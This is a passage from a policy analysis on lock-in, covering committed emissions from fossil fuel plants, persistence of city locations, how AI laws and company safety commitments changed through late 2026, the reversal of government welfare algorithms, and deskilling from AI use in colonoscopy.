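The best-developed measure of physical lock-in is committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if people keep using it as they have in the past. For a power plant, researchers multiply its yearly emissions by the years it has left:

$$\text{committed emissions} = \text{capacity} \times \text{use rate} \times 8{,}760 \times e \times (\text{expected life} - \text{age})$$

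A 1,000-megawatt coal plant that runs at 53% of its capacity and emits 0.867 tonnes per megawatt-hour releases about 4 million tonnes a year. If plants last 40 years, a 10-year-old one would release about 121 million more tonnes, its committed emissions, and a 35-year-old one about 20 million. Retiring both five years early would eliminate all of the older plant's committed emissions but only a sixth of the younger one's.

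*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) gave the first global estimate of how much CO2 existing equipment would emit. It put the total at 496 billion tonnes between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) put the figure at 658 billion tonnes for equipment in use in 2018. China accounted for 41% of this. Its coal plants were only 11 years old on average, compared with 40 years in the United States.

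Tong and colleagues also show how much the lifespan of equipment matters. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but existing industrial equipment had committed emissions of 162 billion tonnes, compared with 64 billion for the whole transport sector. Vehicles last about a third as long as industrial equipment.

The global figure is based on the assumption that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years and run at their historical rates. It ranges from 226 billion tonnes if they last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity to 1,479 billion tonnes if they last 60 years and run at 80%. Committed emissions therefore estimate what this equipment would emit if nobody intervened. That is closer to a measure of durability than of entrenchment, because a plant with large committed emissions could still be cheap to close.

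Rhoden still uses a global total of over 650 billion tonnes, but the amount the world can emit has shrunk. In 2019, Tong and colleagues compared their estimate with a remaining budget of 420 to 580 billion tonnes for limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project now puts that budget at 170 billion, or about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme believes the chance to avoid passing 1.5°C is lost. Retiring infrastructure early can still limit how far and for how long temperatures exceed it.

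Closing existing equipment five years earlier than usual would avoid roughly 70 to 100 billion tonnes of emissions, about half of the remaining budget. A newer forecast by Edianto and colleagues covers only coal. They used machine learning to find what influenced the age at which 1,697 coal units retired between 2010 and 2020, then applied the results to 6,541 units operating or under construction. They forecast an average retirement age of 33 years, compared with 40 in their reference case, and emissions after 2025 of 114.5 billion tonnes, 38% lower than in the reference case.

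This forecast is probably too optimistic. The model was trained only on retired units, which repeats the censoring problem, since the units that will last longest were still running. China also accounts for about 65 billion of the 70 billion tonnes saved. Its past retirements came early, at around 20 years, largely because the government closed small, dirty plants to improve air quality. Those closures are weak evidence of how long its larger, newer plants will run.

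The order of closures affects emissions too. *Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement*, a paper on China's fossil fuel industry, notes that retiring the most polluting equipment first cuts emissions faster for the same loss of energy. A carbon price doesn't necessarily produce that order. In Rhoden's model, gas plants close at about €45 a tonne and lignite plants at about €68, although lignite emits nearly three times as much per megawatt-hour. Lignite is so cheap to mine that plants burning it can absorb a higher carbon price.

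### Whether cities return to where they were

A power plant eventually wears out, but a city can stay in the same place even after all its buildings have been replaced. Economists ask whether cities have only one stable pattern of locations or several. If there is only one, geography determines where people live, and cities will return to the same pattern after a disaster. If there are several, a large enough shock can move people permanently, because they want to live and work near each other, wherever that is.

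In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) used the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether large-scale destruction permanently changes the relative sizes of cities. Bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities. Some cities suffered far more than others, so they could compare wartime losses with population growth after the war. The typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima returned to its earlier growth path by about 1975.

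This is what we would expect if a city had only one stable pattern, but it could also happen if there were several. Survivors still owned land in the old cities, roads and railways still led there, and people may have returned because they expected others to. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, by Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi, models the recovery of central Hiroshima and includes a second possible outcome in which the centre never recovers. If the model is right, the same city could have settled into a different pattern had people expected it to.

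Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied towns that kept their buildings after their original advantage disappeared. Early American traders had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the goods overland, a practice called portage. Towns grew at these sites, including Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia. Canals and railways later made portage unnecessary. Many of the sites lie where rivers cross the fall line, a geological boundary that runs down the eastern United States, so Bleakley and Lin compared them with other places along the same line and rivers. The portage sites are still much more densely populated, and their lead hasn't shrunk.

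This pattern is more consistent with several possible stable outcomes than with only one. Sunk cost is a less convincing explanation, because most nineteenth-century buildings have since needed replacing. People kept investing in the same places because other people were already there. Some sites may have kept other advantages, such as a good place for a bridge, but those advantages would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

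In *Resetting the Urban Network*, Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch (2018) compare the towns of Britain and France. Both countries had Roman towns, but urban life largely disappeared in Britain after the western empire collapsed, while many French towns survived. When towns revived in the Middle Ages, those in Britain more often grew up at new sites with access to navigable water, which had become more important for trade. French towns were more often on or near Roman sites, and this difference is still visible today.

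The comparison of Britain and France suggests that town locations can settle into more than one stable pattern, and that a town network that survives without interruption can keep people in worse locations for centuries. But the two countries differed in many other ways, and studying more towns in each doesn't solve that problem.

The clearest case of a permanent move is Germany's main air hub, which was in Berlin before the Second World War. It moved to Frankfurt after the division of Germany left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany, and it stayed there after reunification in 1990. In *History and Industry Location* (2011), Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf found that differences in local demand and other economic conditions were too small to explain Frankfurt's lead. Airlines prefer a hub with many connections, and moving it would also mean paying for new terminals.

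| Study | What changed | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Bombing destroyed buildings | Cities recovered their relative size | One resting point, or a shock too brief to reach another |
| Portage sites | Transport made the sites' advantage obsolete | Towns stayed and grew | Several |
| Roman towns | Urban life collapsed in Britain but not in France | Britain's towns moved more | Several |
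| German air hub | Division cut Berlin off for over 40 years | The hub moved and stayed | Several |

The length of each shock may explain why Japanese cities recovered and Berlin's air hub did not. The bombing was over within months, and people could rebuild on the same land. Germany's division outlasted most aircraft and terminal equipment, so airlines had replaced nearly all of it at Frankfurt before Berlin became available again.

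### Whether persistence studies overstate their evidence

The portage and Roman studies belong to a large literature on persistence, which finds traces of old events in present-day places. Morgan Kelly argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these findings are much less certain than they look, because nearby places tend to resemble each other.

Suppose a researcher has data on 500 districts, but neighbouring districts are so alike that all 500 provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. The true margin of error is then about five times what a standard calculation gives. A result that appears to be five standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance, is actually about one standard error away.

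Kelly re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, as climate or income might. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson confirm in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) that two unrelated variables can seem strongly linked if both vary smoothly across space. They propose corrections, such as comparing differences between nearby places.

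Hans-Joachim Voth (2021) defends the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*. There is good reason not to dismiss it wholesale, because studies differ in how much they depend on broad regional patterns. A study that compares modern trust with medieval trade across a whole continent is very exposed to Kelly's criticism, while one that compares places a few miles apart, or the same place before and after a shock, is less exposed. History may still have had an effect when a study fails Kelly's test, but the data aren't enough to distinguish it from other things that vary by region.

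The bombing and air hub studies are probably the least affected, because both follow places through a sudden change. Bleakley and Lin compare portage sites with other places on the same rivers, which removes much of the regional pattern. However, they have far fewer river crossings than local data points.

### When reversal is cheapest

Closing a plant is cheapest just before its owner has to make a large investment in it. Suppose the old coal plant above faces no carbon price and needs an overhaul costing €150,000 per megawatt to run for another ten years. Annual profits of €25,300 per megawatt over those ten years are worth about €195,000 today at 5% interest. Leaving aside demolition, the owner would accept about €45,000 per megawatt to close the plant before the overhaul, but would want €195,000 afterwards. A refit meant to make a plant cleaner can have the same effect. Edianto and colleagues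 expect that adding carbon capture or equipment to burn other fuels would encourage owners to run coal plants for longer.

Infrastructure choices are easiest to change before construction. Tong and colleagues estimated that power plants proposed by the end of 2018 would add 188 billion tonnes of committed emissions. More are still being proposed, including about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for American data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030*.

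Waiting until equipment is old makes closing it cheaper but avoids fewer emissions, as with the 35-year-old plant. The equipment's value per tonne of emissions can matter more than its age. Power and industrial equipment was worth about $10 per tonne of its committed emissions, while transport equipment was worth over $200, according to Tong and colleagues' figures. Retiring power plants early therefore destroys much less value per tonne than retiring transport equipment early, if affordable replacements are available.

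Age is a less useful guide when assets depend on each other, because they rarely wear out together. Suppose gas boilers last 20 years and the pipes that supply them last 60. If a town bans new gas boilers today, the newest ones could need gas for another 20 years. If the pipes are due for renewal in five years, the town must either renew them for a shrinking number of users or pay people to replace working boilers. If it had banned new boilers 15 years earlier, the last boilers and the pipes would have worn out at about the same time.

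Cities are even harder to move because their buildings are replaced at different times. When one owner rebuilds, the neighbours are staying, so the best site is usually the old one. A town can therefore replace everything in it over a century without moving ever becoming cheap.

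## How AI laws and company commitments have held up so far

Governments and AI companies adopted their first rules for advanced AI in 2023, so it is too early to tell how durable even the oldest are. The table shows their status in early December 2026. By then, politicians or companies had ended, postponed or redirected all six of the rules and bodies from 2023 or 2024.

| Rule or body | Legal form | Adopted | What happened | Time to change |
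|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Company policy | September 2023 | Company dropped it, February 2026 | 29 months |
| US order on AI | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | New president revoked it, 20 January 2025 | 15 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government body | November 2023 | Minister changed its name and remit, February 2025 | 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Government body | November 2023 | Commerce secretary changed its name and remit, June 2025 | 19 months |
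| Colorado AI Act | State law | May 2024 | Legislature replaced it, May 2026 | 24 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | EU regulation | June 2024 | EU legislators postponed them, July 2026 | 25 months |
| Texas AI law | State law | June 2025 | Took effect January 2026 | None so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law | December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | State law | May 2026 | Governor signed it despite a request for a veto | None so far |
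| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | 29 September 2026 | Two months old | None so far |

We can't tell from these cases how often AI rules fail. Some are well known partly because they changed, and unchanged rules rarely make the news. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 131 AI bills that states enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If states had since repealed ten of them, about 92% would remain law.

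Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 led to the end of the executive order, the American institute's new remit and a federal campaign against state AI laws, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of a rule's legal form from the effect of how controversial it was. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge at any time but kept it for 29 months, longer than the EU kept a timetable that only its legislators could change.

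### Orders, institutes and company promises

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies dozens of tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 executive actions with one signature and lists the AI order in a single line. The order had been safe until then because only a president could revoke it and Biden did not want to.

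A change of party doesn't end every order. In 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, and Biden's AI order later amended that declaration. When Trump reported to Congress in March 2025 that he had revoked the AI order, he added that the 2015 emergency remained in effect. The revocation also didn't automatically undo what agencies had done under the AI order. Trump told two White House officials to review all actions taken under the 78 measures he had revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

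The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order by more than four months. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)). It stayed within NIST, the national standards agency, which described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST 2025). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Carvao (2025) argues that the new name reflects a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

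Britain had made a similar change in February. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the name "AI Security Institute" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a government statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

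In both countries, the party that created the institute has since lost power. Neither institute has ceased to exist by Lewis's definition, but some of the work their founders intended has ended.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in its September 2023 policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It needed nobody else's consent to change this pledge, and a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under this version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause is hardest on a company when its rivals are close behind, so the commitment no longer applies when it would have constrained Anthropic most.

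The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also easy for its signatories to abandon. Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore gradually stop complying without outsiders being able to tell when. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the document allows for the same steps to become law later, which would make them harder to drop.

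### Laws that changed before they applied

The EU AI Act had the most demanding procedure for change of the six early cases. The European Commission must propose any amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree to it. The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025, and both agreed to it within eight months. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

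The amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would have had to start meeting the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considers the original date practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it.

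The Omnibus treated different parts of the Act differently.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Kept them and added two bans |
| Duty to ensure staff understand AI | February 2025 | Weakened it to supporting their learning |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Kept them |
| Duties to label AI content and disclose AI use | August 2026 | Kept them, with four extra months for some labelling |
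| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus postponed the best-known duties but also strengthened enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained powers to investigate, inspect and impose periodic penalties.

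Duties already in force mostly held up better than those that had not yet started, as we would expect if rules become harder to reverse once people have adapted to them. But the duty on staff understanding was weakened after more than a year in force, and most of the labelling and disclosure duties started on time. The duties that started early may also have been easier to meet.

A study that counted only repeals would record the AI Act as intact, even though no company has yet had to meet its high-risk duties. The delay will also have some permanent effects, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Many stand-alone systems launched during the extra 16 months will therefore escape the duties, although systems for public authorities face stricter terms.

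Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new start dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension. The duties will begin on those dates unless legislators act, but the same was true of the original date, and legislators postponed it before it arrived.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect in its original form. The 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators first postponed it from February to the end of June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can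 Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC says the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis already had reservations when he signed the original law.

Both laws changed weeks or days before companies had to comply. Opponents have the strongest reason to act when compliance costs are about to begin, and changing a law wastes less money before companies have paid to comply, much as closing a power plant is cheapest just before an overhaul.

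New York's RAISE Act is now at this stage. Under the act, developers of the most powerful models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If it takes effect on schedule, that will be some evidence against the pattern, though the largest developers may already do much of what it requires.

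### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can stop a state from enforcing a law without repealing it, by passing a federal law that takes precedence. This is called preemption. Republicans in Washington have tried several routes to preempt state AI laws:

- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
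- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws it considers too burdensome.
- In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years.
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

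None of these attempts at federal preemption had produced a statute by early December 2026. But the attempts were not independent, because the same administration and its allies in one Congress made them all. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that preemption failed twice when added to unrelated bills, and that Republicans then planned to attach it to a package on children's online safety. Senators who reject preemption in a budget bill might still accept it alongside protections they want. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who helped defeat the earlier attempt, called the March framework a roadmap and welcomed the discussion.

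Even if a federal law overrides state AI rules, much of a state's law might stay in force. The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development, but it would let them enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and decide how their own agencies buy AI (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). Law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat told the Associated Press that a federal law like this could invalidate parts of the Texas law and leave others in force.

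A more important choice is whether the federal rule is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allows 3 days and another allows 30. A ceiling would replace both state deadlines with the federal one, while a floor would replace only the 30-day deadline. State and federal laws are harder to compare when the state law is stricter on audits but looser on reporting.

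In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a plan to make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill may not pass, but if it does, it could protect the strong state laws it originally threatened.

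Under an unusual sunset clause in the June draft, both its freeze on state laws and the safety duties it placed on developers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). At a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". A temporary freeze could also have lasting effects if the legislators who wanted state laws had moved on to other issues by the time it ended.

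The lawyer Andy Jung argues that state AI laws get harder to preempt the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding different ones (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). Each new law gives more people a rule to defend, but it also raises the cost of complying with many sets of rules, which gives companies more reason to lobby for preemption. Attempts could become more frequent but individually less likely to succeed, so it is unclear whether the chance of preemption in a given year is rising or falling.

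### How rising attention could make AI rules less durable

Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums suggests that laws last partly because people stop paying attention to them. But attention to AI has been rising. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in the November 2026 elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

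If attention stays high, AI rules will probably be less durable than the typical state ballot measure, though Freitas-Groff's data suggest only a modest difference. Attention also helps the losing side try again. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one by the same legislator a year later. In 2026, Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He plans to bring it back in the next session.

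These second attempts matter as much as repeals for counterfactual persistence. Suppose that after twenty years, 60% of narrowly passed AI rules are in force, along with 45% of those that narrowly failed. Passing a rule would then have raised its chance of being in force by 15 percentage points, compared with more than 40 in the referendum data. Supporters of AI regulation would lose more of the rules they passed, but more of the rules that first failed would pass later. High attention makes any particular rule less secure, but it doesn't necessarily weaken regulation overall.

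The exit poll is an imperfect guide to which AI rules people will revisit. It combines AI with data centres, and some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills. Few voters follow the details of how companies must document their models, so obscure provisions might persist for the usual reason that nobody gets round to changing them. Interest in AI could also fall, and rules that survive the next few years might then stay unchanged for decades.

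### Who would defend an AI rule

AI rules will create work for auditors, certifiers and compliance staff, who would lose it if legislators repealed the rules. The June draft would have required the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records and staff. The EU Act requires outside bodies to certify some high-risk systems. Companies that have already paid to comply may also prefer to keep a rule that their competitors have to follow. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, says the industry wants a harmonised national approach rather than preemption for its own sake, which suggests that some companies might defend a single federal rule once they had one.

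There is little evidence yet that AI laws gain supporters once they are in place. The ballot measures in Freitas-Groff's study generally didn't, though a rule that creates paid work for auditors may be more like Social Security, whose recipients defend it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and survived the Omnibus, but the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, so few people can have come to rely on their enforcement. Postponing the high-risk duties also delayed the growth of the group most likely to defend them, because few people can make a living from a duty before it applies.

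People can also come to depend on a system whose purpose later changes. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this but doesn't test it with data. The model covers governments that use AI for their own administrative decisions, not governments that regulate AI companies. Because AI output is uncertain, officials in the model add fixed criteria, records and reviews, which together sort each proposed action into "pass" or "flag".

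In the model, legislators first set the safeguards, public bodies then adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and finally a new leader, who may be an autocrat, inherits the system. Clear criteria make open violations easier to catch, but insiders also learn from them which questionable actions will pass. Peterson argues that once the safeguards deter open violations, reforms that increase both auditing and standardisation can make abuse easier.

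A leader who wants to turn a regulator against opponents would normally have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some might refuse or leak the plan. With an AI review system, a few loyal officials could revise each case until it passed. Later democratic governments might struggle to remove the system because so much routine work relied on it.

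## AI systems and infrastructure that others come to rely on

An AI system can be hard to remove even if no law protects it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) suggests that AI becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but each part of this test could be measured. For example, measures of how hard a system is to replace could include the cost of a replacement, the time it takes, or the share of users who could manage it.

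### Welfare algorithms in the United States

Peterson's warning that governments could come to depend on AI review systems rests on a theoretical model. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) tracks six real systems in state and county welfare programmes, scoring each at two or three points in time on six features, such as how well appeals work and who bears the consequences of mistakes. A system leans toward support if the state bears them, and toward control if welfare recipients do.

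Dedyaev argues that ordinary budget politics pushes these systems toward control, because officials can count the fraud they detect but not the crises they prevent. New York's labour department, for instance, claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but couldn't document the figure for state auditors.

The main evidence that reversal is harder than adoption comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in 2013. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision to adopt it with the nine years of legal action and the $20 million settlement needed to reverse it.

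This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry. The automated fraud findings lasted only from 2013 to 2015. The nine years end with the 2024 settlement, so that figure mostly measures how long victims waited for compensation. The settlement, about $500 per accused person, gives little indication of what it cost the agency to manage without the automated findings. Counting only a "single decision" also leaves out the cost of buying and building the software.

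Some of the other cases look more like general inertia than a one-way drift. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, nine years of outside evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny changed none of the six features of a child-protection screening tool. Dedyaev accepts that changing an established system in either direction takes a lot of outside pressure.

Dedyaev identifies five features that seem to block drift toward control:

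- The state bears the cost of errors, for example by helping someone who didn't need it.
- People exercise judgement before the system produces a result, instead of only reviewing it afterwards.
- No law ties people's entitlements to the system's output.
- Outside researchers evaluate the system continuously.
- A statute commits the programme to a supportive goal.

Legal rules can bind people to an algorithm's decision. In Illinois, if people on Medicaid don't choose a health plan, an algorithm assigns them one, and they can't switch after 90 days.

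The first four features come from a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County, which didn't drift in its first four years. Since that programme had all four, it can't show which of them mattered. The fifth comes from Washington State, where legislators twice passed ordinary laws to strengthen support for young people leaving foster care. One researcher did all the scoring. The article also describes MiDAS, which started in 2013, as a product of the pandemic. Its list of features is a reasonable set of hypotheses but needs testing on more systems.

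### How often organisations drop algorithms

Governments do cancel algorithms, often without a court order. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that had been paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 31 were already in use, 12 were still in development or had only been piloted, and 18 were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance. Only the 31 are clear evidence that governments can give up systems they have started to use.

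The most common reason was doubt within government about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Many cases had several causes.

In the report's detailed case studies, the start and end dates are between 1 and 11 years apart, with a median of 4. Some of these periods include years of planning for systems that never launched. The case studies also cover only systems that ended, so they probably understate how long government algorithms last. Most governments don't publish a register of the algorithms they use, so nobody can calculate what share of government algorithms end each year.

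Owners can cancel an algorithm quickly if they are willing. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against public and private algorithms, 24 of which succeeded in at least one place. Oregon decided to drop a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Cases decided by courts or regulators took far longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to overturn an algorithm that cut home care. But campaigners usually go to court when the owner refuses to give way, so these cases were probably harder from the start.

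Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 systems (about 4%) that their owners had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. The database collects controversies and the search left out systems that were later reinstated, so the 4% isn't a failure rate for AI systems. They also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects. Many of these had ended before launch, usually because of technical problems, cost or changing priorities. Early cancellations rarely make the news, so public records probably make AI projects look harder to stop than they are.

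Stopping an algorithm doesn't undo its past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system after deployment never reopened the decisions it had made. Oregon, for example, did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. In the United Kingdom in 2020, however, exam boards withdrew grades set by an algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. A useful measure of reversal would therefore record how long a system stayed in use after people first documented its harms and what share of the affected decisions officials reopened.

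### Whether people can still do the work

An organisation can only go back to working without AI if its staff still know how. This can be measured by removing the AI, testing how well people perform, and timing how long they take to regain any lost skill. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on a screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors working without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it.

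A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
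|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from what it had been before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. A fall as steep as the one in the earlier study is just outside that range. But AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

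AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that using AI in training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, although the researchers studied only six doctors.

Theoretical models make much more alarming predictions. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human skill $H$ and the share of work that people delegate to AI, $D$, on scales from 0 to 1:

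$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

In the model, people gain skill through practice at a rate set by $\alpha$ and lose it through disuse at a rate set by $\beta$. A small constant, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, allows people with no skill to start learning. In simulations, skill falls sharply once AI is about 85% as capable as a human. Park and colleagues describe total dependence as nearly irreversible.

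Recovery is slow because the model assumes that people with little skill learn slowly. The model also ignores past skill, so someone relearning a lost skill needs exactly as long as a complete beginner. If people stop using AI, the equation implies that they regain half of full skill in about $4.6/\alpha$. Fitting the model to national mathematics scores gives an $\alpha$ of 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, a beginner who never used AI would need about 350 years to reach half of full skill, so the value can't describe how individuals learn.

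The forgetting rates are also weakly supported, because each field's rate comes from a single observation. The rate for medicine comes from the fall in adenoma detection that the Norwegian trial didn't reproduce. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots on a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill.

Park and colleagues recommend doing 20% of tasks without AI. The exact figure is no more reliable than the model behind it, but regular unassisted work would at least let employers notice a decline in skill while they still have people who can teach it.

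A group can also come to depend on AI even when each member acts sensibly. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses game theory to argue that each person can gain by relying on AI without checking it, while everyone loses as shared standards of accuracy fall. Hila describes a possible mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

### Data centres and chips

Data centres combine equipment that wears out quickly with buildings and power supplies that last for decades. The relevant measure of how hard a site is to close is how much its owner would lose by closing it today, after selling what it can and paying what it owes on its contracts.

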